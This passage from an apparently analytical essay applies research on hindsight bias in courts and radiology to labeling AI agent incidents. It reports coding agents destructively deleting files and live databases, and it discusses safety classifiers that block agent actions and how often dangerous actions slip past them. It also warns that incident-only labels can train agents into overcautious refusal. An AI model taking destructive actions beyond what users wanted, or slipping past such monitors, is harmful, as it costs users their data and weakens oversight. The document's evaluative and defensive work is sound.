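Arkes and colleagues, Conklin, and Weber and colleagues all measured estimates of probability or risk, not judgments of whether someone had acted unreasonably. A lower estimate changes the verdict only if it falls below the probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile. In the storage-volume example, an engineer's check cost $400 and losing the database would cost $200,000, so the check was worthwhile if the chance of live data was above 0.2%. If hindsight led a reviewer to put that chance at 5%, Conklin's warning, which lowered estimates by about a quarter, would reduce it to 3.7%. The reviewer would still call the deletion unreasonable, even if the true chance was 0.1%.

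Few studies have tested whether a correction changes an actual verdict. Stallard and Worthington (1998), in *Reducing the Hindsight Bias Utilizing Attorney Closing Arguments*, looked at whether a lawyer's final speech to the jury could reduce the bias. The Jury Expert (2013) reports that significantly fewer mock jurors found negligence when the defense lawyer built the case around four elements:

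- a plausible alternative to what happened;
- information that became available only afterward;
- repeated appeals to focus on the time before the outcome;
- an explicit caution against "Monday-morning quarterbacking", or criticizing a decision with the benefit of hindsight.

This is the best evidence that a correction can change verdicts, but it doesn't show that the verdicts became more accurate, because a persuasive defense might also win over jurors who had no hindsight bias. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of the four elements, and the caution alone may have little effect. In JD Supra's *Don't Just Warn About Hindsight*, a trial consultant describes two recent mock trials in which the defense told jurors to consider only what people knew at the time. The jurors kept citing the outcome as proof that the problem had been obvious.

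In Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, reading both endings and hearing the expert's figure changed ratings of negligence and blame as well as probability, but participants gave these ratings on seven-point scales and did not have to reach a verdict. The stronger instruction about the auditor changed how jurors evaluated the auditor as well as the risk. Nobody has shown that listing reasons, or being warned before reading the facts, has the same effect.

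### Reading a scan without knowing about the lawsuit

Withholding the outcome from reviewers avoids the need to correct their bias afterward. Radiology allows an unusually clear test of this approach, because a reviewer can look at the same image as the doctor accused of missing something.

*Objective Determination of Standard of Care* (Semelka, Ryan and colleagues, 2010) used a CT scan from a settled lawsuit. Four expert witnesses for the patient had identified three findings that the original radiologist hadn't reported: two fractured vertebrae and a 1-millimeter widening of joints in the spine. The researchers sent this scan and five from other patients to 31 other radiologists, without saying that one had led to a lawsuit. According to Live Science's *Use of Expert Testimony Questioned in Malpractice*, the radiologists were asked to read all six as they would in an emergency room.

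None of the 31 blinded radiologists reported the first fracture or the widened joints, while 19 (61%) reported the second fracture. Semelka and colleagues conclude that the blinded readers did not confirm the experts' interpretation. That is fair for the first two findings, but most of the readers did see the second fracture. The study doesn't address whether it is negligent to miss something that 61% of radiologists notice, but it gives a court or a company a much better starting point for deciding that than an expert's claim that the fracture was obvious.

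The study can't show that knowing the outcome caused the difference. The four experts were also working for the patient's side, and a lawyer may have chosen them because they saw something wrong. *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making* (Littlefair, Brennan and Mello-Thoms, 2016) came closer to showing this by having 12 radiologists read the same 40 chest images twice. The first time, they learned only that the patients had a cough. Two weeks later, they learned that every patient had been diagnosed with a lung tumor six months after the image was taken, and which lobe it was in. They didn't know the images were the same.

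On the second reading, the radiologists located more of the real nodules, but they also raised more false alarms in the lobe they had been told about and fewer in the other lobes. Since everyone read the images in the same order, practice may explain part of the change, but it wouldn't easily explain why false alarms rose in one lobe and fell in the others. Telling a reviewer which of an agent's actions caused the damage might similarly make them more likely to find a real warning near that action, and also to read one into a harmless log entry.

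### What it takes to blind a reviewer

Hiding the outcome isn't enough if the reviewer can guess it. Hugh and Dekker quote a radiologist who, whenever a lawyer sends images, immediately wonders "what was missed on these films?" They argue that the only way to recreate the original conditions is to mix the disputed images, unannounced, into a stack of routine ones. They cite a proposal to do this with slides in disputes over missed cancers, but say it almost never happens in Australian legal practice.

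Adding ordinary cases also discourages reviewers from being too suspicious. A pathologist in daily practice has to worry that a false alarm will lead to unnecessary surgery, but one who examines a single disputed slide for a lawsuit does not. Similarly, someone who labels only accident logs can call every action careless without ever wrongly flagging a log that ended well.

A 2022 consensus statement on breast cancer, *Use of Diagnostic Imaging Modalities in Modern Screening, Diagnostics and Management*, tells experts to simulate the real situation and use only the information available at the time of the disputed decision. This doesn't blind them to the outcome unless somebody else removes the later results first. According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, a start-up called Clear Review blinds lawyers' experts by giving them a group of scans that includes the disputed one without identifying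 it.

The main drawback is the time reviewers must spend. Semelka and colleagues needed 186 readings to evaluate one disputed scan. A company could use far fewer people, but if it mixed each incident with nine ordinary logs and each log took two hours to review, one incident would take 20 hours of work instead of two. The extra 18 hours would at least produce labels for the ordinary logs, some of which might turn out to be near misses that nobody had noticed.

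All ten logs would have to stop at a similar point, such as just before a deletion, so that the cut didn't reveal which one was the incident. Somebody who knows the outcome has to choose that point, and could choose the wrong action. The reviewers also can't be people who helped restore the database, which in a small company may rule out everyone who understands the system.

None of these experiments had blinded reviewers reach a verdict in a real dispute. Semelka and colleagues' radiologists reported what they saw and never had to decide whether the original doctor was negligent. The best evidence that blinding changes verdicts comes from the studies described earlier in which one group was given the case without an outcome. In Plaum and colleagues' abdominal pain case, the share of doctors who considered the care adequate was 40 percentage points higher without an outcome than with a bad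 one. A company could see a difference that large from blinding its reviewers if they don't suspect that something went wrong.

### Revealing the outcome last

Reviewers eventually need to know what happened, if only to assess how severe an incident was. Forensic scientists deal with a similar problem by revealing information in a fixed order, a practice called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner first records the features of a mark from the crime scene, and only then sees the suspect's print. The examiner can revise the first analysis, but has to document the change. Radiopaedia, a reference site for radiologists, similarly suggests forming your own interpretation of a scan before reading earlier reports, to avoid repeating someone else's mistake.

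For an agent incident, the reviewer would judge the action from the log up to the decision, save the verdict and reasons, and only then open the rest of the log. This takes less work than mixing in ordinary cases, since it adds only one step and a form that locks the first answer. But a reviewer who knows that the company reviews only accidents will still suspect that the action ended badly.

Kneer and Skoczeń's first remedy is the closest test of this procedure. Participants estimated the risk before learning the outcome, but the outcome still affected their second estimates and their judgments of the farmer. If a company asks for an initial judgment but stores the one the reviewer gives after reading everything, it may lose most of the benefit, which is a reason to keep the first answer. However, the participants committed only to an estimate of the risk. People who have already written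 down that an action was reasonable may be less willing to change their minds, but the experiment didn't test that.

Locking the first answer completely would also be a mistake, because the rest of the log may contain fair evidence about the decision, such as a later entry showing that the agent had received a warning missing from the earlier record. The company could let reviewers add a second verdict if they name the new evidence and explain what it shows about what the agent knew or could have checked. The loss of the database alone would not justify a second verdict. Keeping both verdicts would also let the company count how often reviewers change their minds after bad endings and after harmless ones.

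## Legal rules meant to limit judgment by hindsight

Courts had to deal with hindsight long before psychologists measured it. A negligence case usually begins after an accident, and a judge or jury must decide whether someone took reasonable care beforehand. Rachlinski (2000) argues in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts* that courts often can't get an unbiased answer to that question, and that many legal rules make sense as ways to work around the problem.

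### A bias that courts work around

Rachlinski starts from the flood experiment he ran with Kamin. The precaution cost $100,000 a year and would have prevented $1 million in damage, so it was worth taking only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Most people who judged before the flood put the chance below 10%, while most who judged afterward put it above. A city that followed the majority's advice and skipped the precaution would therefore have lost at trial.

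Rachlinski doubts that warnings or exercises can fix hindsight bias in a courtroom. Courts could demand stronger proof of negligence, but that might correct the bias too little or too much. Instead, they usually exclude information that nobody could have had before the accident, or compare the defendant's conduct with a standard that already existed. They also refuse to let a suit go ahead if the only evidence of negligence or fraud is the bad outcome.

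Rachlinski wrote in 2000 that no known method lets people judge in hindsight as they would have in foresight. In experiments since then, reading about both possible outcomes or hearing an expert's probability estimate has reduced the bias, but his claim still seems broadly right. The theory explains why a legal rule might help, but doesn't show that it does. Courts often adopted these rules for other reasons, and researchers have tested only a few of the rules.

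### Reviewing how directors decided

Under the business judgment rule, American courts generally don't hold company directors liable for a decision that turned out badly if the directors informed themselves first and had no personal stake in it. *Making sense of business failure* (Strohmaier, 2020) quotes the reasoning behind the rule: "a reasoned decision may seem a wild hunch viewed years later". A court can ask what the directors read and whom they consulted without deciding whether their plan was wise.

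Directors can also lose under this rule when the result looks good. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against directors who had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, even though the buyer was offering well above the market price. A reviewer should treat a near miss in roughly the same way, faulting a careless decision even if it caused no harm.

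There seems to be no experiment on whether the rule makes judges less biased, and looking at the process may not be enough to do so. Rachlinski describes New York courts that judged trustees by "conduct rather than performance" but still held some of them liable, possibly because of hindsight. The Rotterdam supervisors wrote almost entirely about the diagnostic process, yet they found more faults in it after a bad outcome.

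Rachlinski points out that process rules encourage people to build a paper trail. An AI agent can produce one with almost no effort. A reviewer should therefore give the agent credit for the checks it ran, and little or none for paragraphs it wrote about risk.

The business judgment rule also excuses ordinary carelessness, which makes sense only for deciding who should pay. A company that wants to know whether an action was a poor choice can examine how the decision was made, as the rule does, without excusing carelessness.

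### Professional custom

According to Rachlinski, doctors aren't liable for malpractice if their care matched prevailing medical custom. For other defendants, following a custom or a safety regulation is evidence of care but isn't conclusive. The custom existed before the accident, so jurors can judge the defendant's conduct against it without estimating how likely the injury was.

Relying on custom works only if the court can establish the custom without hindsight. An expert who knows that the patient died may describe a stricter custom than doctors really follow. The anesthesiologists' sense of prudent practice shifted with the severity of the injury. A written protocol, or a count of what doctors did in similar cases, would be safer evidence.

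Common practice can also be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most tugs didn't carry radios at the time. In the storage-volume example, a company might find that its own engineers rarely list the machines using a volume before they delete it. An agent that skipped this check would be following common practice but still acting unreasonably, because the check takes one second.

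### Judging police force from the scene

*Graham v. Connor* (1989) began when Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed orange juice, hurried into a convenience store, saw the line and hurried out. A police officer named Connor found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in. Other officers arrived, handcuffed Graham and ignored a friend's explanation that he needed sugar. Graham suffered a broken foot and other injuries, and Connor then learned that nothing had happened in the store.

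The US Supreme Court ruled that judges must assess an officer's use of force from the perspective of a reasonable officer at the time, not "with the 20/20 vision of hindsight" (opinion on FindLaw). The test is objective, so the officer's motives, good or bad, don't affect it.

The rule against hindsight excludes facts learned after the event, whichever side they help. FLETC's *The “No 20/20 Hindsight” Rule*, a training page for federal officers, explains that judging Connor by what he later learned about the store could violate the rule. Excusing him because he learned the next day that Graham had a violent criminal record would also violate it.

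Events before a use of force count in judging whether it was reasonable. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), an officer jumped onto the doorsill of a car as it began to drive away and shot the driver two seconds later. The lower courts considered only those two seconds. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that limit because earlier events can show whether a reasonable officer would have seen the driver's behavior as a threat.

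The justices left open how to treat an officer who helped create the danger. The same question arises if an agent fills a disk with its own temporary files and then deletes a user's folder to stop the system from crashing. The deletion might look sensible on its own, so the reviewer needs the whole log up to that point and may have to label the earlier action too.

People can still judge a decision by its outcome after watching a recording of it. Roche, Fenimore and Taylor (2022), in *But did they get it “right”?*, showed 943 young American adults the same body-camera video of officers using deadly force, then told each of them one of four randomly assigned outcomes. People considered the officers' actions more appropriate when told that the civilian had held a weapon. The video was short, ambiguous and poorly recorded, so some people may have reasonably used the outcome to work out what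 they had seen, and the study doesn't separate that from bias.

There is little evidence about the wording of the *Graham* rule. *What Is Reasonable?* (Kaylor, 2025), a master's thesis with 102 participants, compared instructions based on *Graham* with California's, which tell jurors to consider all the events and actions involved. The choice of instructions made no difference to the verdicts. But 87% of the mock jurors found the officer guilty, so a difference would have been hard to detect, and the study had no comparison group that was unaware that the officer's conduct had been fatal.

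Judges don't always follow a rule against hindsight. In US antitrust cases about attempted monopoly, courts are supposed to assess a company's chance of success at the time it acted. Leslie (2019) finds that several courts have instead looked at how the company performed in later years. Later performance may be fair evidence of how strong the company already was, but using it can also introduce the bias the rule is meant to prevent.

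### Keeping later repairs out of the verdict

*Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs in US federal courts from using a safety measure taken after an accident to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. The committee that drafted it reasoned that a repair isn't an admission of fault, because accidents also happen to careful people. It quoted Baron Bramwell, an English judge who in 1869 rejected the idea that the world must have been foolish in the past just because it "gets wiser as it gets older". But the committee gave more weight to a practical concern, that people might put off repairs if plaintiffs could use the repairs against them in court.

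*How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters* (Chao, 2019) tested whether jurors hold repairs against defendants. More than 1,700 mock jurors watched a roughly 15-minute video about one of two cases. In one, a tenant had fallen down a steep staircase, and some jurors learned that the landlord later added a landing. In the other, a snowboarder had been hurt, and some jurors learned that the manufacturer later redesigned the board. In both cases, plaintiffs won more often when jurors knew about the change. All the jurors knew about the accident, so learning about the repair added to any bias the accident had already caused.

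Simply telling jurors not to treat the repair as proof of fault had no significant effect in either case. In the staircase case, also explaining that the rule is meant to encourage people to fix problems reduced the effect of the repair but didn't eliminate it. In the snowboard case, even this longer instruction made no significant difference.

Telling jurors about the redesign also helped the snowboard manufacturer by significantly reducing the amount the plaintiff would have received (*p* = 0.04), according to Chao's *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures*. Average damages fell from $310,000 to $259,000, and the rate of contributory negligence, meaning carelessness by the plaintiff, rose from 31% to 46%, though neither change was significant by itself. Chao suggests that the manufacturer seemed less blameworthy because it had fixed the problem. The staircase case showed no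 such effect, so the finding needs replication.

A company's later repairs could distort a label in either direction. After the PocketOS accident, Railway decided to delay API deletions. That change might make the agent's request look more obviously dangerous or make the whole incident look less serious, but it has no bearing on whether the agent chose well.

### Splitting the trial

A judge can split a civil trial so that the jury decides liability before it hears evidence about damages. The jurors then decide whether the defendant was careless before they learn how severe the harm was, such as how many operations the plaintiff needed. They still know that somebody was hurt, because otherwise there would be no trial.

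Defendants seem to do better in split trials. Hans Zeisel and Thomas Callahan found this in a 1963 study of personal injury cases in a federal court in Chicago, although the court hadn't randomly assigned cases to the two kinds of trial. Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens reported a similar result in 1990 from an experiment with mock juries. Neither result shows that verdicts became more accurate, since some of the defendants who benefited may have been careless.

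Splitting a trial should reduce the effect of severity seen in the anesthesiologists' judgments, but it would do little for the jurors in the flood experiment, who knew that the flood had happened. Similarly, a company will solve only part of the problem if it hides the repair bill from its reviewers but tells them that the agent deleted a live database.

### When the reviewer has to know the answer

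Hindsight is especially hard to avoid in patent cases. An invention qualifies for a patent only if it wouldn't have been obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. But the people who decide this have usually already read an explanation of how the invention works.

*Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) reported the first test of this effect in patent law. 271 Patent Blog (2006) describes a later experiment in the same line of research, in which mock jurors read about an invention based on a real patent that had been challenged in court. They learned about the field, the earlier inventions and the problem the inventor was trying to solve. Some jurors judged in foresight and others in hindsight, and the legal instructions they received also varied.

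Mandel found that knowing the invention distorted decisions about whether it was obvious more than hindsight distorts other legal judgments. 271 Patent Blog reports that people who called the invention obvious in hindsight were more confident than those who called it obvious in foresight, and that answering as a jury didn't reduce the bias. So neither a confident reviewer nor a panel whose members all know the outcome offers much protection against this bias.

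An explicit warning didn't reduce hindsight bias in a patent case. Telling jurors that the other side wanted them to be "Monday morning quarterbacks" didn't either, though it had reduced the bias in a commercial case, according to 271 Patent Blog's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006).

More surprisingly, Mandel found that factual evidence didn't cure the bias either. The evidence concerned facts that hindsight can't easily change, such as whether the invention met a long-felt need or sold well immediately. Rachlinski considers patent law a good example of adaptation because courts look at such facts. Mandel's *Patently Non-Obvious II* also tested a rule that made challengers show some earlier suggestion, teaching or motivation to combine known ideas into the invention. The rule didn't cause the errors its critics feared, but it didn't clearly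 reduce the bias.

These results suggest that a more concrete standard is not enough to protect a reviewer from hindsight. This may be because the jurors still had to decide whether the invention was obvious, and the facts were only extra evidence. Someone who knows the answer can also find a hint of it in almost any earlier document. The judges who ignored the drugs in the trunk had more settled rules to follow and far more practice applying them.

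Mandel recommends splitting the decision about obviousness, both in jury trials and at the patent office, and describes this as the only known way to eliminate hindsight bias. To eliminate it, the split has to keep the invention from jurors and examiners until they have judged what a skilled person could have come up with, which goes further than separating liability from damages. In *Another Missed Opportunity*, Mandel (2008) criticizes the Supreme Court for acknowledging hindsight bias in *KSR v. Teleflex*, a major patent case, but doing too little to combat it.

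### Rules that grew out of losses

The law on trustees, who invest money for other people, shows how hindsight can affect rules as well as verdicts. In 1830, the highest court in Massachusetts told trustees to invest the way prudent people manage their own affairs. This rule was supposed to be more flexible than the older English one, which protected trustees only if they bought investments on a short approved list.

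Rachlinski writes that in practice, courts waited until an investment lost money and then searched for evidence that it had been too risky. One court made a trustee pay for losses on two investments that made up less than 4% of a large and varied portfolio, because the companies' prospectuses contained some "disquieting information". Another court held a trustee liable for failing to foresee the stock market crash of 1929.

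As such rulings accumulated, courts and legal treatises came to treat whole types of investment as speculative, including shares bought with borrowed money and junior mortgages. Trustees avoided them, even where they would have been a sensible part of a diversified portfolio. Rachlinski estimates that this delayed the use of modern portfolio theory in trust law by about three decades. Clear rules should limit the influence of hindsight, but courts had arrived at these rules partly through judgments made in hindsight.

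Rachlinski acknowledges another possible explanation. Some of these trustees had chosen odd investments, and the courts may have suspected them of serving their own interests. But the courts' reasoning relied openly on how the investments had turned out.

Rachlinski also suggests that judges protected directors and doctors from hindsight, but not trustees, because judges more easily recognize a bias in juries than in themselves and usually decide trust cases without a jury. A company might therefore protect better against hindsight bias if the people who write its review procedure aren't the ones who review the incidents.

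### Deference or strict liability

Rules that keep out hindsight can also protect people who really were careless. Rachlinski concedes that courts may overreact to the bias, that excluding evidence of repairs keeps out some relevant information, and that courts can use hindsight bias as an excuse to dismiss suits from plaintiffs they dislike. In a similar dispute in patent law, Lunney and Johnson's *Not So Obvious After All* criticizes the fear of hindsight and argues that the nonobviousness requirement weakened as courts guarded against it.

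Rachlinski replies that accurate judgments would be better than any of these rules, but courts can't get them, so the mistakes that deference causes should be compared with those that biased juries would make. This argument is good if the bias is large, but weaker for decisions that hindsight barely affects.

The reply is also weaker for a company that labels AI agents. A court can hardly find jurors who don't know about the accident, but a company can give a reviewer a log that stops before the deletion. It doesn't need to excuse borderline actions in advance if it can get a less biased judgment of them. Excusing too much may also do more harm than it would in court, because many copies of an agent can repeat the same careless action.

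Strict liability avoids the choice between deference and bias. Whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were, so nobody has to decide in hindsight what was reasonable. People still have a reason to take worthwhile precautions, because they must pay for any harm they cause.

Suppose a hosting company's agent deletes customers' volumes, and each unchecked deletion carries an expected loss of $200. A check costs $150 and would halve that loss, so it isn't worth buying. The table shows what the company can expect to pay per deletion under strict liability and under a negligence rule. For the negligence rule, it assumes a jury so affected by hindsight that it blames the company for every unchecked loss but excuses every loss after a check.

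| Liability rule | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $200 | $250 |
| Negligence with hindsight bias | $200 | $150 |

Under strict liability, the company sensibly skips the check, which costs $150 and prevents only $100 of harm. It pays for the check under the biased negligence rule because the check also protects it from lawsuits.

Under strict liability, customers who expect full compensation have less reason to keep backups. Some legal scholars have therefore suggested it mainly for cases in which the victim couldn't have taken precautions. Strict liability also doesn't determine how to label the agent's action, because the hosting company could compensate a customer without anyone deciding whether the agent had made a poor choice. The company would still need to know that before using the case to train the agent.

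Courts will still have to judge foresight wherever the law requires fault. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a way for courts to assess AI systems that have caused harm and trace the fault to developers, deployers or users, since the systems themselves can't be sued. A court would treat a system's predictive processing as a proxy for foresight and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. Because the court would know about the harm, it would still need something like the *Graham* rule to reduce the risk of judging what the system should have predicted by what happened.

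### What reviewers can borrow

A company can judge an action by the rules in force when the agent acted, as courts do with custom. This requires keeping dated copies of the agent's instructions and the company's procedures. If nobody had written a rule about checking volumes, the company can add one after the accident, but the new rule should apply only to later deletions. Someone would then have to decide whether the earlier agent should have checked anyway, and Mandel's results are a reason to choose a person who doesn't know the outcome.

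To review the process, a reviewer records what the agent looked up, what it was told and which checks were available, and only then decides whether the action was reasonable. Courts refuse to accept a bad outcome as the only evidence of negligence. A labeling form could apply the same rule by rejecting the label "unreasonable" until the reviewer cites a warning that was on record when the agent acted, or a check the agent could readily have run. Reviewers could still search harder for faults after a disaster, but they couldn't base the label on the damage alone.

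Later fixes should go in a separate document, preferably one the reviewer doesn't see until the verdict is final. Chao's results suggest that telling reviewers to ignore a fix they already know about would be less reliable. One exception in Rule 407 would be useful here. It lets a court consider a later repair when the defendant disputes that a precaution was feasible. Suppose the agent's developers insist that it could not have found out which machines were using the volume, but an engineer finds out the next morning with the same permissions and an existing command. That is fair evidence that the check was possible, although the reviewer still has to decide whether the agent had enough reason to run it.

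## What post-incident labels do when they train or constrain an agent

A wrong label does little harm in an incident file, but if a company uses it to train an agent or tune a classifier, it can affect every later action of the same kind. The damage depends on which actions the company labels and how fairly its reviewers judge them.

### Eleven thousand deletions

Suppose a hosting company's agents delete 11,000 storage volumes in a year. The agents check 10,000 of them first by running a command that lists the machines using the volume, and 0.1% of these deletions still destroy live data. They skip the check for the other 1,000, and 2% of those deletions destroy live data. Deleting a volume after the command lists no machines is reasonable, but skipping the check is not, because it takes only one second. The company labels a deletion "unsafe" if it did harm and "safe" otherwise.

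| | Labeled "unsafe" | Labeled "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Checked (10,000) | 10 | 9,990 |
| Unchecked (1,000) | 20 | 980 |

If the labels are read as judgments of the agents' decisions, a third of the "unsafe" labels are wrong, because the agent had run the check in those cases. The "safe" labels contain many more errors, since they include 980 of the 1,000 unreasonable deletions. The company therefore catches only 2% of the unreasonable deletions. It recorded every outcome accurately, so these errors don't require a biased reviewer.

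The company can get the right answer from the same outcomes by calculating rates. Dividing harms by deletions gives 0.1% with the check and 2% without it, so skipping the check makes a loss 20 times as likely. If a lost database costs $200,000, the check prevents an expected loss of 1.9% × $200,000, or $3,800, per deletion. If training included all 11,000 deletions and penalized the agent for each loss, the average penalty would be 20 times as large for unchecked deletions as for checked ones.

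If the company keeps only its 30 incidents, it can't calculate these rates. Every deletion in that set ended badly, so an agent trained on it may learn to avoid deleting anything. To avoid this, the company could review the 30 incidents and a random tenth of the harmless deletions, rather than all 11,000 deletions. The sample should include about 98 unchecked and 999 checked deletions, and multiplying those two numbers by ten restores the original proportions. Epidemiologists study rare diseases in much the same way, by comparing patients with a sample of healthy people.

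Even a complete set of harm labels isn't enough to determine which actions are unreasonable, because someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A classifier trained on all 11,000 deletions could learn the correct probabilities. But if it had to give each deletion its more likely label, it would label them all safe, because even unchecked deletions end without harm 98% of the time.

Estimating harm rates also takes a lot of data. If the company had only 100 unchecked deletions, there would be a 13% chance that none of them did harm, which would make skipping the check look safe. The rates can also mislead if agents skip the check mainly when they have good reason to think a volume is empty, because the 2% would then understate the danger of skipping it everywhere. A reviewer can look for such reasons in the decision-time record, so the company needs both the rates and the reviews.

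### When a new rule is right but the old action was reasonable

Suppose the ten checked deletions went wrong because the command leaves out machines that are switched off, and nobody knew this. The agents acted reasonably, and their labels should reflect that. But the company now knows that a checked deletion has a 0.1% chance of destroying live data, and it has to decide whether to keep allowing such deletions.

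Blocking an action pays if the expected harm is greater than the value of completing it:

*p* × *H* > *V*,

where *p* is the chance of harm, *H* is its cost and *V* is the value of one completed action. With *p* at 0.1%, blocking pays if one harm costs more than 1,000 completed actions are worth. Deleting a volume saved $600 a year in the original example, so 1,000 deletions are worth $600,000. The company shouldn't block checked deletions if a lost database costs $200,000, but it should if one costs $5 million. In that case the new rule is right even though every agent that acted before it was reasonable.

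A single incident gives only a rough estimate of the risk. One harm in 1,000 actions is compatible with a true rate from about 0.003% to 0.56%, so the break-even point could be from 180 to 40,000 completed actions. Ten harms in 10,000 actions narrow that range to about 540 to 2,100. A company that writes a rule after its first accident should therefore plan to review it once it has more data.

Blocking is also rarely the only option. A 48-hour delay like Railway's would cost about $3 in storage fees per volume. If each lost database cost $200,000 and customers noticed half of the mistakes in that time, the delay would prevent $100 of expected loss per checked deletion, so it would be worth adopting long before an outright ban.

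OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* reports that when the company's coding agent failed to apply an edit, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again. OpenAI calls this "correct in the limit", but an interruption between the two steps could cause the user to lose the file. OpenAI planned to train future models not to do this and to limit risky sequences of edits in the meantime. It could justify both changes without deciding whether the earlier deletions were unreasonable.

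Incidents alone can be enough to find a useful rule. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to develop best practices that helped sharply reduce deaths. Malpractice claims, like reports of agent incidents, can't show how often harm occurs. But they can reveal a hazard, which is enough to justify a precaution that is easy to adopt. Justifying a burdensome precaution also requires an estimate of how common the harm is.

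How a rule is worded matters as much as the decision to write one. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a security system for agents whose first safety check scores each proposed action from 0 to 1 by its tool, its arguments and the files it would touch. A command to drop a database scores 0.95. The system immediately blocks any action that scores above an upper threshold and sends those with middling scores to a model that also reads the agent's recent reasoning. A score based only on the command can't distinguish a checked deletion from an unchecked one.

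In the example, a rule against all deletions would prevent 30 losses totaling $6 million but give up $6.6 million in savings. A rule requiring the check would prevent about 19 losses totaling $3.8 million and add only 1,000 one-second commands. The company can write this better rule only if its labels record whether the agent ran the check.

### What benchmarks count as a violation

Researchers who test agents also have to decide whether a failure requires actual harm. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 750 everyday tasks, such as ordering food or booking travel, each with an added trap. One trap led an agent to request another customer's orders. The system refused because the user ID didn't match, but the benchmark still counts the request as a violation. This is the right way to judge a choice, because the agent would have made the same request if the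 system had granted it.

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen et al., 2026) tests whether written instructions for ordinary tasks also make agents more likely to act on harmful requests. It counts only the violations that agents carry out. Of 151 runs that were safe without the instructions, 50 became unsafe with them. In 24 of those 50, the agent broke a safety rule but failed to complete the harmful task, so counting only completed harm would have missed almost half.

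The two benchmarks would probably label the refused request the same way, since the agent did send it. They differ on actions that a guard stops before they run, which Zhang and colleagues don't count. Adding such a guard reduced the rate of unsafe actions they measured by 24 to 46 percentage points. That result measures how well the guard protects people's data but doesn't show that the agent chose better actions. If a company labels only executed violations, an intercepted deletion will look the same in its training data as one the agent never attempted.

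Counting attempts doesn't remove every form of hindsight. Risky-Bench tells its model judge which text is the trap, but the agent had to notice it among ordinary shop descriptions and tool outputs. Its labels show whether the trap worked, not whether a careful agent would have spotted it. Zheng and colleagues also told their human annotators to give ambiguous cases the "most safety-critical interpretation". This suits a benchmark that searches for weaknesses, but an agent trained on such labels could become too cautious.

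Other scoring systems include the outcome in the judgment. In *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026), models rated the risk of whole agent runs, including the results, from 1 to 5. A 5 means "severe or realized harm", and 3 or more counts as unsafe. A careless action may score at least 3 whatever its outcome. But a deletion that the agent checked first, and that deserves a 1, could receive a 5 because it destroyed live data, and the company would store it as an unsafe action.

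When Anthropic analyzed Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Separate scores are better than one combined score, but the second scale doesn't measure whether the action was reasonable. For example, a user might explicitly ask an agent to delete a volume without knowing that it holds live data, and the agent might have seen a warning about it.

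### Anthropic's action-blocking classifier

Anthropic's classifier can block an action without anyone deciding who is at fault. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it goes beyond what the user wanted, makes an honest mistake, follows hidden instructions in something it read, or pursues a goal of its own. In all four cases, the classifier blocks the action, and the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The session stops or returns to human approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

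A wrong block therefore usually leads to one retry, which makes some false alarms acceptable. The first stage of the classifier is a quick filter that wrongly blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions. A second stage reasons about everything the filter flags and reduces the false alarm rate to 0.4%, but it also raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%.

These error rates depend heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a study that placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side to make it hard to tell what the user had permitted. In another test, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid professional testers one clearly dangerous command each in the middle of a coding session, then gave the same commands to the classifier.

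| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions by its employees' agents | 17% | 0.4% |
| BestHub, deliberately ambiguous targets | 81% | 19.8% |
| Anthropic, planted dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Human testers, same planted commands | 86.4% | Not reported |

The 17% comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

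Some of the 52 labels may be less vulnerable to hindsight than others. An employee who refuses an action judges it before anyone knows its outcome, so the refusal is an ex ante label. A flag added after the session may reflect the damage the action caused. Anthropic reports only the total, but a company that collects both kinds of label could easily store them separately.

Refusals are good labels, but they miss most of the dangerous actions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, and the testers caught only 13.6% of the planted commands. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Treating every approved action as safe would be the same mistake as treating every deletion that turned out to be harmless as safe.

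Blocked actions would also make poor training labels without further review. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier with Anthropic's error rates misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it would correctly block about eight and wrongly block about 40, so about five out of six labels made from its blocks would be wrong.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the circumstances of an action. Before the agent runs a Git command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives information about whether any such work exists. An incident can lead to an improvement like this without making the classifier more likely to flag every similar command. In the storage-volume example, the equivalent would be to give the classifier the list of machines using the volume.

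### How OpenAI trains against destructive actions

The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across changes a user had made while the model was working. To address this, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits during training and rewarded GPT-5.3-Codex for leaving them in place.

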